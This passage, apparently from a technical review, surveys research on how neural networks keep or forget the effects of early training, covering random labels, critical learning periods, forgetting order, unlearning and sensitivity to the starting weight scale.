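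*Putting a Face to Forgetting* (2026) analyses a simplified model in which all the relevant features are known in advance. In this model, features that a new task doesn't use receive no gradient, so they remain stable, although weight decay may degrade them. A network could therefore recover its test accuracy while keeping unused features from the first stage.

The dip also helps explain why correcting the labels gradually did harm. Although these networks started with only wrong labels, they spent hundreds of epochs on a mixture of right and wrong ones, and training on such a mixture leaves moderately useful features. In Liu and Mou's experiments, gradual changes preserved a network's ability to fit new labels. Together, the two studies suggest that a gradual change can keep a network trainable without protecting its accuracy on new images.

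### Copying the answers into a fresh network

Igl and colleagues then tested whether a new network could regain the lost accuracy by training on a damaged network's predictions. They recorded the class each damaged network predicted for every training image, and trained a network with new random weights on these predictions for 1,000 epochs. The new networks matched the test accuracy of ordinary training without using the true labels.

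This is less surprising given that the damaged networks were wrong on at most 0.2% of the training images, or about 100 out of 50,000, so the fresh networks were learning almost exactly the true labels. As in the experiment by Mao and colleagues, the damage barely showed in predictions on the training images. Two networks could agree on nearly all of these images and still differ by more than eight percentage points in test accuracy.

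Copying is more practical in reinforcement learning, where the training data change as the system's behaviour improves and there is no fixed set of correct labels to return to. Igl and colleagues periodically copied a game-playing system into a fresh network, which improved its scores on unseen levels of several video games, even when all the systems were trained with weight decay.

### What random labels teach the first layer

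A probe on the last hidden layer can miss useful features in earlier layers. In *What Do Neural Networks Learn When Trained With Random Labels?*, Maennel and colleagues found such features in the first layer and traced them to the training images.

A first-layer unit in a convolutional network typically takes a patch of 3 by 3 pixels as input. With three colour values per pixel, the patch contains 27 numbers, and the unit has one weight for each. Neighbouring pixels tend to be similar, so these numbers are correlated. The patches' principal components are perpendicular directions, ordered from the one along which the patches vary most to the one along which they vary least. In 5 by 5 patches from CIFAR-10, the variance along the first component was more than eight times that along the second.

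Let $\Sigma_x$ be the covariance matrix of the patches, which records how their numbers vary together, and $\Sigma_w$ the corresponding matrix for the weights of the first-layer units. The two are aligned if every principal component $v_i$ of the patches is also one of the weights:

$$\Sigma_x v_i=\sigma_i^2v_i,\qquad \Sigma_w v_i=\tau_i^2v_i$$

Here $\sigma_i^2$ is the variance of the patches in that direction, and $\tau_i^2$ is the variance of the weights in the same direction. Maennel and colleagues proved that training on random labels produces this alignment, on average over random initial weights, if the inputs follow a normal distribution with mean zero.

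The proof uses symmetry. Reversing every input along one principal component gives a dataset exactly as likely as the original, and because the labels are random, they fit both equally well. Reversing the starting weights along the same direction also leaves their probability unchanged. The first layer only multiplies weights by inputs and adds the results, so the two reversals cancel and the network makes the same predictions. Gradient descent then takes mirror-image steps, so every set of trained weights is as likely as its mirror image. On average, the weights in different principal directions are therefore uncorrelated.

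Real photographs satisfy these assumptions only roughly, but the first layers of networks trained on CIFAR-10 with random labels were still close to alignment. The first layers of networks trained with correct labels were also close, probably because such small patches contain little information about what a picture shows. Alignment therefore cannot be used to distinguish a network that has memorised random labels from one trained on correct labels.

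Maennel and colleagues tested whether alignment explains faster learning. In a small convolutional network, they took the first-layer weights learned from random labels and replaced them with random weights that had the same covariance. The new network learned just as fast, within measurement error. The faster learning therefore came from the covariance of the weights rather than their individual values.

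They could even produce a head start without a first stage, by calculating the weights of three layers directly from the principal components of the images and of each earlier layer's output. The table gives the accuracy of a small network after 1,000 steps of training on true labels:

| Source of the three convolutional layers' starting weights | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
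| Standard random weights | 58% | 53% |
| Calculated from the images | 68% | 56% |
| Earlier training on random labels | 78% | 57% |

The random labels helped the network fit its training images much more than they helped it with new ones. When the researchers calculated the weights from the 16 least variable components instead of the 16 most variable, test accuracy after 1,000 steps was only 44–47%.

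### How later layers can slow learning

The first stage can also slow later training. In their main example, Maennel and colleagues trained VGG16 on 20,000 CIFAR-10 images with random labels. They then scaled each layer's weights back to their original overall size, because training on random labels tends to enlarge the weights, which can itself change the learning speed. Finally, they gave the network a new output layer and trained it on 25,000 different images.

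After 120 epochs of first-stage training with 5 random classes, VGG16 learned the second set of images faster than a network starting from random weights, but after 80 epochs with 50 random classes, it learned more slowly. Both results held whether the second set had real or random labels. The initial weight scale and learning rate also differed slightly between the two settings, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the number of classes. With real labels, the pretrained networks in both settings ended with lower test accuracy than networks trained from scratch, but Maennel and colleagues did not investigate why.

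The researchers traced the slower learning in the second stage to the later layers. These networks use units that output zero whenever their total input is negative. A unit that outputs zero for an image contributes nothing to the prediction and receives no gradient from that image. In the setting where learning was slower, training on random labels left many later units active for only a few images. When the second stage began, the activity of these units fell abruptly and did not recover, so the network had fewer working units to learn with.

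A wider layer can compensate for this. In small networks with 64, 128 or 1,024 units in the last hidden layer, the slowdown shrank as the layer grew. Across more than 3,000 trained networks, a first stage on random labels often sped up later training and rarely slowed it. Some of these were residual networks whose weights the researchers did not scale back, so larger weights may explain part of their speed-up.

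All these experiments used new images in the second stage, so the true labels never contradicted anything the network had memorised, unlike in the experiment by Mao and colleagues. The results show what random labels can leave in the layers, but not how fast a network replaces wrong labels it has memorised.

### Critical learning periods

In biology, a critical period is a stage of early development when a temporary problem can do permanent damage. A cataract in infancy, for example, can impair a person's sight even after surgery. Achille, Rovere and Soatto looked for the same effect in neural networks in *Critical Learning Periods in Deep Networks* (2017), damaging the images instead of the labels.

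To imitate a cataract, they shrank each CIFAR-10 image to 8 by 8 pixels and enlarged it again, which destroyed the fine detail. They used a larger AllCNN than Mao and colleagues did. They trained the networks on these blurred images for varying numbers of epochs, and then trained every network on sharp images for another 160 epochs.

If the blur lasted beyond the first 40 to 60 epochs, the network's final test error was much higher, up to three times that of an ordinary network. To find the most sensitive time, Achille and colleagues also blurred the images for just 40 epochs, starting at different points. The damage was greatest when the blur began around epoch 30, while an ordinary network's accuracy was still rising quickly. Blurring late in training did little or no harm.

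The learning rate fell by 3% per epoch, so a network first given sharp images after 100 epochs had to correct the damage at only about a twentieth of the original rate. However, the critical period also appeared with a constant learning rate. It appeared in a ResNet-18 and in a fully connected network trained on handwritten digits, and the damage was greater in deeper networks.

Networks recovered fully from other early changes, including upside-down images and permuted labels. Unlike random labels, permuted labels give every dog the same wrong label and every ship another. The network can still learn to tell dogs from ships, and only its last layer has to change afterwards.

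Achille and colleagues also replaced each image with a fixed pattern of random noise, so that the network could only memorise which label went with which pattern. This did lasting damage, but clearly less than blurring. They argue that a network learns nothing about photographs from noise, but learns from blurred images that photographs have no fine detail. The first-layer weights support this explanation. An ordinary network's weights included patterns that pick out fine detail, but after a long period of blur the weights were all smooth, and they stayed smooth after training on sharp images.

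To see how training was changing the network, Achille and colleagues measured the trace of the Fisher information matrix:

$$\mathrm{tr}(F)=\mathbb{E}_{x}\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim p_w(y|x)}\left\lVert\nabla_w\ln p_w(y|x)\right\rVert^2$$

Here *x* is an image, *w* is the list of weights, and *y* is a class drawn at random from the network's predicted probabilities. The gradient measures how much the log-probability of that class would change if each weight changed slightly. The trace is large when small changes to the weights would change the predictions a lot. Achille and colleagues treat the trace as a measure of how strongly the network's connections affect its output.

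In ordinary training, the trace of the Fisher information rose quickly, then fell as test accuracy levelled off. The network's sensitivity to temporary blur rose and fell at about the same times. The later decline is called a forgetting phase, but the term refers to the fall in Fisher information, not the loss of any particular answer.

The trace could also have declined simply because the network became more confident. As confidence rises, the gradients with respect to the class scores shrink, and so does the trace. The average squared size of those gradients is 0.9 when ten classes have equal probability, but only about 0.018 when one class has probability 0.991 and the others have 0.001 each. A fall in the trace therefore does not by itself show that the network has discarded information.

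In networks trained normally, the middle layers had most of the Fisher information. After 100 epochs of blur, the top layers had most of it, and the middle layers still had little even after training on sharp images. When the blur ended earlier, some of it moved back to the middle layers. Noise concentrated the Fisher information in the lower layers, which Achille and colleagues suggest may make recovery easier.

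A blurred start can also change the hidden layers much more than test accuracy suggests. Kleinman, Achille and Soatto (2022), in *Critical Learning Periods for Multisensory Integration in Deep Networks*, fed the left and right halves of each image into separate branches of a network that later joined. They blurred the right half at first, and then trained the network for 180 epochs with both halves sharp. For each unit in the last hidden layer, they calculated

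$$\frac{V_L-V_R}{V_L+V_R}$$

where $V_L$ is how much the unit's response varies when only the left half changes, and $V_R$ is the same for the right. A value of 0 means that the unit responds equally to both halves, and 1 that it responds only to the left.

In a network trained without blur, most units responded about equally to both halves of the picture. When the right half was blurred for long enough early in training, most units responded almost only to the left half, even after 180 more epochs with the right half sharp. Test accuracy fell less because the left half was often enough to identify the picture.

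Kleinman and colleagues compared this with linear networks. In a single-layer linear network, temporarily removing one input did not affect how the network learned to use the others. With two layers, the removal delayed the learning of another useful input. The network still eventually reached the best solution, whereas the nonlinear networks remained impaired.

How much a period of bad data harms a network also depends on the training objective. Kleinman and colleagues trained a vision transformer on pairs of video frames, and for a time the two frames in each pair came from unrelated videos. When the network was learning to name the action in the video, the mismatched frames lowered its final accuracy by up to 20%. They did much less harm when the network first learned to fill in hidden parts of the frames and then learned to name the action.

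### Whether partly useful training is worse than useless training

Igl et al. and Achille et al. both found more lasting harm after partly useful early training than after useless training. Experiments by Lee et al. don't contradict this, because at most half of their first-stage labels were random.

The difficult case is the work of Liu and colleagues, in which a first stage on entirely random labels lowered ResNet18's test accuracy by almost 29 percentage points under plain SGD. Their training recipe differed from that of Igl and colleagues in several ways:

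| Second stage | Momentum | Weight decay | Initial learning rate | Harm from a useless first stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Igl and colleagues | 0.9 | 0.0005 | 0.0003 | Little |
| Liu and colleagues, plain SGD | None | None | 0.1 | Large |
| Liu and colleagues, momentum and weight decay | 0.9 | 0.0005 | 0.1 | Almost none |

Liu and colleagues also found that useless early training did almost no harm when they used the same momentum and weight decay as Igl and colleagues. Igl and colleagues further found that these settings do not prevent harm from partly useful early training.

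Weight decay probably did not work in the same way in both studies, however, because its effect depends on the learning rate. With learning rate η, weight decay λ and momentum β, each step eventually shrinks a weight that receives no gradient by a fraction of about

$$\frac{\eta\lambda}{1-\beta}$$

With Liu and colleagues' settings, weight decay shrinks such a weight by 0.0005 of its size per step, which would leave less than a trillionth of its original size after the first 150 epochs. With Igl and colleagues' settings, the fraction is only 0.0000015. Assuming batches of 128 images, the weight would still have about 63% of its original size after all 800 epochs of the second stage. Weight decay alone could have erased the first stage in Liu and colleagues' networks, but not in Igl and colleagues' networks.

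Something else must have helped Igl and colleagues' networks recover. Their first stage was milder than Liu and colleagues', with only one label per image. Igl and colleagues also left out batch normalisation, so any large weights from the first stage would not have lowered the effective learning rate in the same way. Running their two-stage experiment with plain SGD, with and without batch normalisation, would help separate these explanations.

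The claim that partly useful training does more harm than useless training therefore holds only for some training recipes. It seems to require a second stage that can replace useless features but tends to keep adequate ones. Plain SGD can leave a network close to a solution based on memorisation, whether or not the network's features are useful for the new task.

Mao and colleagues used plain SGD and random labels, so legacy features are an uncertain explanation for the higher test error they found. Linear probes on each hidden layer at the end of the first stage would help test it. If the probes predicted the true labels poorly at every layer, the network would have had few useful features to reuse, and leftover memorisation would be the more likely cause. Reuse could still be part of the explanation if probes on the early layers did well, as the work on alignment suggests they might.

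### Whether the path matters beyond the endpoint

Two networks can develop similar hidden layers through different training paths. In *The Information Geometry of Representation Formation*, Krishnagopal (2026) asked whether the path contains information that the endpoint lacks. The study measures paths much as Mao and colleagues did, but uses the activity of a hidden layer instead of the network's predictions.

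At each recorded moment, Krishnagopal took the hidden layer's responses to a fixed set of examples, subtracted the average response, and calculated

$$\rho=\frac{H^\top H}{\mathrm{tr}(H^\top H)}$$

where *H* is the resulting table, with one row per example and one column per unit. The matrix ρ records how the units vary together, regardless of the overall size of their responses. The Bures distance, a standard measure of the difference between such matrices, then gives the length of each step along the path. Krishnagopal defines the tortuosity of the path as

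$$\tau=\frac{\text{total length of the path}}{\text{distance from start to end}}$$

A value of 1 means that the hidden layer took the most direct route, and larger values mean that it took detours.

Tasks that required a network to combine more pieces of information produced less direct paths. In one test, small networks learned to classify whether an odd or even number of their first *k* inputs were positive. When they reached 75% accuracy, the average tortuosity was 1.01 when *k* was 1 and 4.18 when *k* was 4. A similar pattern appeared in a residual network that classified combinations of CIFAR-10 photographs.

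Krishnagopal then tested whether tortuosity predicts how much a hidden layer changes afterwards. She trained 120 small networks, 30 on each of four tasks, for 180 epochs, and then for another 30 epochs on the same task. Among networks with the same task, those that had taken less direct paths changed more during the extra training (standardised coefficient 0.87). Their hidden layers also changed more when small random changes were added to the trained weights (0.51). The distance from start to end predicted neither outcome.

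The networks used every training example at each step, so the weights and the optimiser's internal state at the end of the first 180 epochs together determined how training would continue. Tortuosity must therefore have reflected something already present in them, perhaps that some networks were still changing quickly. The only endpoint measure in this comparison was the distance from start to end, a single number that may not have captured this.

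The networks also trained on one task throughout, so the study does not test whether training on wrong labels first has a lasting effect on the hidden layers. Tortuosity could help test this if researchers measured it separately in each stage. They would also need to compare individual responses, because ρ does not record which example produced which response. Two networks could have the same ρ even if one groups dogs together and the other groups them by memorised labels.

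## Which individual examples are forgotten, and when

When a network continues training on new data, it forgets some old labels faster than others. It usually forgets wrong labels early, because it keeps training on similar images with correct labels. Correct labels can last much longer, even for images that took a long time to learn.

### Catastrophic forgetting

*Continual Learning and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024) defines catastrophic forgetting as the tendency of neural networks to lose earlier information quickly and drastically when they learn something new. *Behavioral experiments for understanding catastrophic forgetting* (Bell and Lawrence, 2021) traces research on the problem back to 1989 and notes that its causes are still partly unknown.

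To find out when forgetting happens, researchers trained networks with one hidden layer to sort striped patterns into two classes by the spacing of the stripes. The networks forgot much more when the rule for classifying the patterns changed than when only their appearance did. In one series of tasks, the angle of the stripes changed but the spacing that divided the classes stayed the same, and learning the second task raised the average loss on the first only from 0.076 to 0.079. In the other series, the angle stayed the same but the dividing point moved, and the loss on the first task rose from 0.087 to 1.412.

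Bell and Lawrence found that the first gradient on a new task predicts how much a network forgets the old one. The larger the gradient's largest component, the more the loss on the old task rose, with a correlation of 0.87 for striped patterns and 0.83 for pairs of handwritten digits. Replacing random labels with true ones is an extreme change of rule, and the network starts out confidently wrong, so the first gradients are large. This fits how quickly the networks in the Mao experiment forgot the random labels. But an average loss doesn't show which examples a network has forgotten.

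### Continuing on the other half of the data

*Characterizing Datapoints via Second-Split Forgetting* (Maini, Garg and colleagues, 2022) measured when a network forgets each training example. The researchers split a training set randomly into two halves, trained a network on the first half until it fitted every label, and then continued training on the second half alone. An example's forgetting time is the first epoch of the second stage after which the network never again predicts the label that example had in the first stage.

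In the CIFAR-10 experiment, 10% of the images in each half had a random wrong label, and a small residual network was trained with momentum and weight decay. The network soon forgot the wrong labels from the first half but never forgot a large share of the correct ones. Forgetting time separated the two groups with an AUC (area under the curve) of 0.94, which means a randomly chosen mislabelled image had a 94% chance of being forgotten before a randomly chosen correctly labelled one. Guessing would give 0.5.

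Learning time, the epoch from which the network always gave an image its assigned label, was much worse than forgetting time at identifying mislabelled images, with an AUC of 0.74. Many correctly labelled images took as long to learn as mislabelled ones. On CIFAR-10, the network's confidence in each label over the first stage did slightly better than forgetting time, with an AUC of 0.947 against 0.938. Combining learning and forgetting times gave an AUC of 0.958.

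Maini and colleagues also tested whether a network forgets difficult images as readily as mislabelled ones. They mixed CIFAR-10 photographs with handwritten digits, which are easier to classify. Many of the photographs took as long to learn as mislabelled images, but the network did not forget them in the second stage. To test rare examples, they divided CIFAR-100 into 20 broad classes and gave the subgroups within each class between 32 and 500 images. The network took longer to learn images from small subgroups, but subgroup size had little effect on when it forgot them. In artificial data containing all these kinds of example, it forgot the mislabelled ones quickly, the rare ones slowly and the complex ones not at all.

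A language model trained to classify film reviews had also forgotten the wrong label "positive" for the review "Lacks depth" by the third epoch of the second stage.

Early forgetting does not prove that a label is wrong. A network trained to tell horses from airplanes soon forgot airplanes on green backgrounds and horses on blue ones, probably because it was relying on the background. A large network can also learn the second half without forgetting the first if the learning rate is very low, while a very high rate can make training unstable and destroy both old and new answers.

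### Why the wrong labels go first

Maini and colleagues explain the order with a linear model that has far more features than examples. Each image belongs to a group, and each group has its own direction in feature space, perpendicular to the others. An image's features are its group's direction plus random noise. The first half of the data contains one mislabelled, one rare and one complex example, and the second half contains no mislabelled or rare examples.

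Each step of the second stage adds a weighted sum of the second-half images to the weights, and each image's label determines its sign in the sum. An old image's score therefore changes according to how much its features overlap with those of the new images. Suppose the old image is a dog labelled "ship". The second half has many dogs labelled "dog" that share the old image's group direction, so their effects add up and soon flip the prediction to "dog".

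A rare image has no group in the second half, so its overlaps with the new images come only from noise. These overlaps are small and as likely to be positive as negative, so the image's score drifts in no consistent direction and the network keeps the old answer for much longer. A complex image is harder to learn because its group direction is weaker, but correctly labelled members of its group appear in both halves and continue to reinforce the right answer.

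If training continues forever, the model forgets the rare image as well. With the loss function in this analysis, the weights after *t* steps approach

$$w(t)=\hat w\,\ln t+\rho(t)$$

where $\hat w$ depends only on the second half of the data and ρ(*t*) stays bounded. The first stage can affect only ρ(*t*), which the growing first term eventually outweighs. The prediction for the rare image then becomes roughly a coin toss. This differs from a linear model trained with squared error, whose weights stop growing and can keep a trace of old inputs permanently. But because the logarithm grows so slowly, doubling the first term means squaring the number of steps, so a rare label could outlast any practical training run.

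In these experiments, the second stage never shows the first-half images again. The network forgets a wrong label because of what it learns from other images. When the second stage relabels the same images, as in the Mao experiment, it also contradicts each wrong label directly.

The network also starts the second stage in a different state. A network trained on 90% correct labels has already learned to treat dogs alike, so training on new dogs strongly affects its answer for an old one. A network that has memorised only random labels may not group dogs together at first. Forgetting times from the two-halves experiment are therefore a poor guide to how many epochs relabelled images need.

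### When the second task has different classes

When the second stage contains nothing similar to an example, how quickly the network learned that example is a better guide to forgetting. In *Forgetting Order of Continual Learning*, Hacohen and Tuytelaars (2024) trained ResNet-18 networks on 50 of the CIFAR-100 classes and then on the other 50. They measured learning speed as the share of first-stage epochs in which a network classified an example correctly. After the second task, the networks still recognised most of the test images they had learned early but had forgotten many of those learned late.

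Hacohen and Tuytelaars found a correlation of 0.995 between how quickly an image was learned and the share of networks that remembered it. They calculated this after averaging over groups of images, so it exaggerates how well learning speed predicts whether networks will remember a single image. The order of forgetting stayed the same when they mixed some first-task images into the second stage. Keeping more of these images mainly helped the networks remember the ones they had learned more slowly.

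This seems to contradict the finding that networks keep complex images despite learning them slowly. The results probably differ because both halves of the data in that experiment contained the same classes. Training on new photographs of dogs and ships helped the network keep its answers for the old ones, whereas training on the second 50 classes of CIFAR-100 did little to help it retain the first 50.

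Networks also forget and relearn examples within an ordinary training run. *An Empirical Study of Example Forgetting during Deep Neural Network Learning* counted how often this happened and found the most forgetting among mislabelled images, none of which stayed learned throughout. Training on images a network had forgotten at least once also seemed to help it remember images it had never forgotten. In a comparison by Maini and colleagues, however, the number of times an image was forgotten was a poor way to identify mislabelled images, with an AUC of 0.58 on CIFAR-10. They suggest that a network may learn wrong labels so late that it has little time to forget them.

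### Right answers before wrong ones

When right and wrong labels are mixed in a single training run, a network's predictions for mislabelled images change in the opposite order, first towards the true class and later towards the wrong label. Liu, Razavian and colleagues (2020), in *Early-Learning Regularization Prevents Memorization of Noisy Labels*, trained a ResNet-34 on CIFAR-10 with 40% of the labels flipped at random. The network at first predicted the true class for many of the mislabelled images, but eventually memorised the wrong labels.

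They proved that a linear classifier can do the same, so the effect doesn't require hidden layers. The cause is a shift in which examples contribute most to the gradient. Imagine 100 similar photographs of dogs, 90 labelled "dog" and 10 labelled "ship", and a network that chooses between these two classes. With cross-entropy loss, each photograph pushes the score of its label up by an amount equal to the probability the network still gives to the other class:

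| Probability of "dog" for all 100 images | Total push towards "dog" | Total push towards "ship" |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 45 | 5 |
| 0.9 | 9 | 9 |
| 0.95 | 4.5 | 9.5 |

At first, the 90 correctly labelled photographs far outweigh the ten mislabelled ones, and the network learns to call them all dogs. Once it gives "dog" a probability of 0.9, the gradients from the two groups cancel for any feature that all the photographs share. The network can then reduce the loss further only by using details that distinguish the ten mislabelled photographs from the rest, which amounts to memorising them.

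A network's predictions are often correct before it memorises the wrong labels. To prevent memorisation, Liu, Razavian and colleagues added a term to the loss that rewards agreement with these earlier predictions. The term keeps the correct labels influential and largely cancels the influence of the wrong ones.

Ren, Guo and Sutherland (2022), in *Better Supervisory Signals by Observing Learning Paths*, followed individual images and describe the path of a mislabelled one as a zig-zag. They explain it by calculating how a training step on one image *u* changes the predicted probabilities *q* for another image *o*:

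$$\Delta q(o)\approx\eta\,A(o)\,K(o,u)\,\bigl(y(u)-q(u)\bigr)$$

Here η is the learning rate, *y*(*u*) is the label of image *u* written as a list of probabilities, and *A* converts changes in scores into changes in probabilities. *K* measures the similarity of the two images, as in the linear model. Steps on similar, correctly labelled images move the prediction for a dog mislabelled "ship" towards "dog", while steps on the mislabelled image itself move it towards "ship". Once the network has learned the similar images, their errors are close to zero and steps on them hardly change the prediction, so it moves towards "ship".

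To test this on real photographs, Ren and colleagues flipped the labels of 1,000 of the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images. They then counted how many of the 1,000 a ResNet18 assigned to their original, correct class:

| Predictions | Share of the 1,000 images given their true class |
|---|---|
| Start of training | about 10% |
| Best stopping point on held-out images | about 70% |
| Moving average of predictions during training | over 80% |
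| End of training | 0% |

The moving average did better because the predictions for a hard image jump around from step to step. The zig-zag was barely visible in the raw predictions for such an image.

The effect depends on most similar images having correct labels. Ren and colleagues point out that at very high noise levels, predictions no longer move reliably towards the true class. When every label is random, the labels of similar images contradict each other, so the first stage of the Mao experiment would not have taught the network the true classes.

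These two influences, an image's own label and the labels of similar images, also explain the order in which a network forgets wrong labels in two-stage training. If the second stage uses different images, an old image's wrong label stops contributing, and the labels of similar images outweigh it. If the second stage uses the same images with correct labels, both influences favour the true class. The prediction for an image that resembles many others in its class should therefore change sooner than the prediction for an unusual one, so the network might be confident about some images while it is still unsure about others. Recording the predictions for each image during the second stage would test this.

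### Random labels as a way to unlearn

Researchers also use random labels after correct training, to make a network forget particular examples, such as data that someone has asked to have removed. They give those examples random labels and continue training for a while. The goal is a network that matches one retrained from scratch without those examples, which would take more compute.

Dolgova, Sanyal and Stich (2026), in *Do Unlearning Algorithms Learn the Right Features?*, compared eight such shortcuts with full retraining. They trained a small vision transformer on CIFAR-100 and then removed a fifth of the training data. Most of the shortcuts did well on the usual tests of unlearning. The researchers also trained linear probes on the hidden layers to recognise flowers. The probes reached 90.3% accuracy on the retrained networks and 89.7% on the original ones, but only 75.5% after unlearning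 with random labels, the lowest result of the eight. The random labels had damaged features that were useful for much more than the examples the network was supposed to forget.

They also analysed a small model in which two rules can predict the label. One is a simple shortcut that works on every example. The other depends on a combination of two features. It works on the examples to be kept but predicts the opposite label on a small group to be forgotten. In the full data, the evidence for the combination cancels out, so the model learns only the shortcut. If it trains from scratch without the small group, it learns the combination, which comes to dominate the shortcut.

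Random labels do not produce this change. A confident answer to a random label is wrong half the time, so training pushes the predictions for the unwanted group towards equal probabilities. The model achieves this by learning just enough of the combination to cancel the shortcut on that group, and then it stops changing. If the group makes up a fraction ε of the data, the strength of the shortcut relative to the combination approaches

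$$\frac{1-\varepsilon}{2\varepsilon}$$

where strength is the variance of the hidden responses along a feature. For a group of 1%, the ratio is 49.5, while retraining from scratch brings it to zero. Training on the kept examples at the same time leads to the same ratio. A network can therefore return to ignorance about certain examples and still differ greatly from one that never saw them.

Such a difference can stay hidden until training resumes. Suppose two networks give identical class scores for *N* examples, and each then takes one gradient step on example *i*, changing only its last layer. Dolgova and colleagues prove that

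$$\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{\lVert F_{1,i}-F_{2,i}\rVert^2}{\eta^2\lVert g_i\rVert^2}=\lVert\Phi_1\Phi_1^\top-\Phi_2\Phi_2^\top\rVert^2$$

where $F_{1,i}$ and $F_{2,i}$ are the two networks' scores for all the examples after that step, and $g_i$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the scores for example *i* before it. Each row of Φ lists the last hidden layer's responses to one example, so the right-hand side measures how differently the two networks judge which examples are alike. If they differ in this respect, their predictions separate as soon as they learn something new. This could be how the retrained networks in the Mao experiment separated from ordinary ones on the test images.

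### Whether a lost answer is still stored

In *Lost but not erased*, Plantinga, Moore and colleagues (2026) trained speech recognition models on one language and then abruptly switched to another, in their main example from German to French. They used relearning speed to look for traces of the earlier training.

After the switch to French, the model's German was tested by connecting its speech-processing layers, which were still changing, to the original layers that produced German text. Within 4,000 updates, its accuracy at predicting the next piece of a word in German fell to 25.9%, barely above the 25.4% it reached with shuffled input. In French, the model ended up within 0.1 percentage points of one that had never learned German.

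When a model trained on German and then French returned to German, it reached 70% accuracy in 14.3% fewer steps than a French-only model. It also needed 12.8% fewer steps than a model that had switched from English to French, so most of the advantage came from German itself rather than from having learned any earlier language. The trace of German was mainly in the first four of twelve layers, and swapping them with those of a French-only model reduced the advantage the most. Plantinga and colleagues kept the learning rate from falling late in training, so a falling rate cannot have preserved the trace.

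Unlike random labels, German speech has regularities that a network can learn and reuse. The wrong answers that Zhou taught a language model are closer to random labels. Zhou asked questions about invented facts, and trained some models on the correct answer first and others on a wrong one. All of the models then trained on unrelated facts before training on the correct answer.

Models that had learned the wrong answer did not learn the right one any faster than models that had seen the same names and possible answers without any link between them. They needed slightly more updates on average, but in two of three runs the uncertainty was too large to tell whether the wrong answer had slowed them down. Models therefore relearned correct facts faster because they had learned the right answer before, not because they had practiced with the question. The result also gives little sign that an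 early wrong answer makes the right one much harder to learn, at least after other training has weakened the wrong answer.

Whether a network hides old answers or erases them can depend on the new data. Palit and colleagues explain the temporary collapse they found in language models with a small memory model. It represents the subject of each fact by a part shared with every other subject and a part of its own. If all the new answers come from one half of the vocabulary, the errors on the new facts initially push the hidden layer in the same direction. Through the shared part, this moves the hidden states of all the old facts together:

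$$\dot h_a=-\alpha\,\bar\delta$$

Here $\dot h_a$ is the rate at which the hidden state of old fact *a* moves, α is the strength of the shared part, and $\bar\delta$ is the average gradient from the new facts. The model can no longer produce old answers from the other half of the vocabulary, but it still stores the facts, because the hidden states of the old facts keep nearly the same positions relative to one another.

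The shift later reverses because a normalisation layer fixes the size of each hidden state. A large shared component therefore makes the part that distinguishes one fact from another small, and the model needs that part once it has learned the new facts individually. Training then shrinks the shared component, and many of the old answers return. Meanwhile, changes specific to individual facts build up and slowly erase the old answers. In a transformer trained on invented biographies, subtracting the shared shift eliminated the collapse.

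When the new answers came from the whole vocabulary, the common shift largely cancelled out and only the slow, lasting loss remained. CIFAR-10's true labels are spread evenly over ten classes, so a common shift probably doesn't mask the memorised random labels. The network is more likely to forget them image by image.

Training first on random labels can speed up later learning of any labels. A relearning test should therefore compare two copies of the retrained network, one relearning its old random labels and the other learning new random labels for the same images. The test would show that the network had kept some information about the old labels only if the first copy learned faster.

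## Whether training erases the random starting weights

The random starting weights are the earliest influence on a network. Like memorised wrong labels, they can affect later training only through the weights, but they are easier to vary in isolation because an experimenter can multiply them all by a constant without changing anything else. Das, Beneventano and colleagues (2026) used this scaling in *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?* to measure how much of the starting point survives training.

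### Memory of the starting scale

The experiment used ResNet-9, a small residual network with batch normalisation, trained on 40,000 CIFAR-10 images. Each starting weight came from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ/√*n*, where *n* is the number of inputs to the unit and σ sets the scale. Setting σ to 1 is close to standard practice. Combining 25 scales from 0.1 to 2.5 with five optimisers, five batch sizes and ten random seeds gave 6,250 networks. The reported test accuracy for each network is from the epoch with the lowest loss on a separate validation set of 10,000 images.

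They define initialisation memory as the spread in average accuracy across the scales:

$$\text{Mem}=\max_{\sigma}\,\mathbb{E}_s[m(\sigma,s)]-\min_{\sigma}\,\mathbb{E}_s[m(\sigma,s)]$$

Here *m* is the test accuracy of a network with scale σ and seed *s*, and $\mathbb{E}_s$ is the average over seeds.

With plain SGD, a learning rate of 0.001 and batches of 128, average test accuracy fell from 85.0% at the smallest scale to 58.6% at the largest, a spread of 26.5 percentage points (calculated before rounding). Yet average training accuracy was at least 99.5% at every scale. The spread was 4.3 points with Adam, and 4.7 and 4.0 with two related optimisers, AdamW and Muon. Smaller batches reduced the spread for both SGD and Adam, to 22.8 and 1.6 points at a batch size of 16.

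Das and colleagues chose the low learning rate to make memory of the starting weights visible. A standard tuned recipe, with a learning rate of 0.1, momentum, weight decay and data augmentation, reached 94.2% test accuracy from both the smallest and the largest scale at a batch size of 128. They did not test this recipe at the scales in between.

Batch normalisation largely cancels the overall size of the weights, but larger weights still lower the effective learning rate. Weights 25 times as large make it 625 times smaller. The large-scale networks fitted the labels but generalised worse, so the smaller effective steps probably led them to a different kind of solution rather than to the same solution later. Any layers without normalisation could also have contributed.

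The spread measures only how much accuracy varies with the scale of the starting weights, so networks with a spread of zero can still differ in other ways.

A smaller spread is not always a sign of forgetting either. Plain SGD gave a spread of 20.4 points for ResNet-110, less than for the much shallower ResNet-9, but the deeper networks often failed to fit even the training images when they started from large weights.

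### Why fitting the labels is not forgetting

If a network forgot its starting scale by learning the labels, the gap between small and large starts should be nearly gone once it fits them. Das and colleagues recorded validation accuracy when each network first reached 99.5% training accuracy and again after 300 epochs. The gaps between the smallest and largest scales, in percentage points, were:

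| Optimiser and batch size | When the labels were first fitted | After 300 epochs |
|---|---|---|
| SGD, 128 | 22.2 | 24.4 |
| SGD, 256 | 16.2 | 25.4 |
| Adam, 128 | 3.4 | 2.2 |
| Adam, 256 | 5.9 | 2.4 |

With SGD, the gap between the small-scale and large-scale networks was large when they first fitted the labels, and it grew afterwards because the small-scale networks kept improving while the large-scale ones barely did. With Adam, the gap was already much smaller when the networks first fitted the labels, and it shrank further afterwards.

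Training for longer with SGD did little to reduce the spread. Das and colleagues ran it for 5,000 epochs at a constant learning rate, with five scales and a single seed. The spread stayed at about 26 points with a batch size of 128. With a batch size of 16, it was 21.9 points, compared with 22.8 after 300 epochs.

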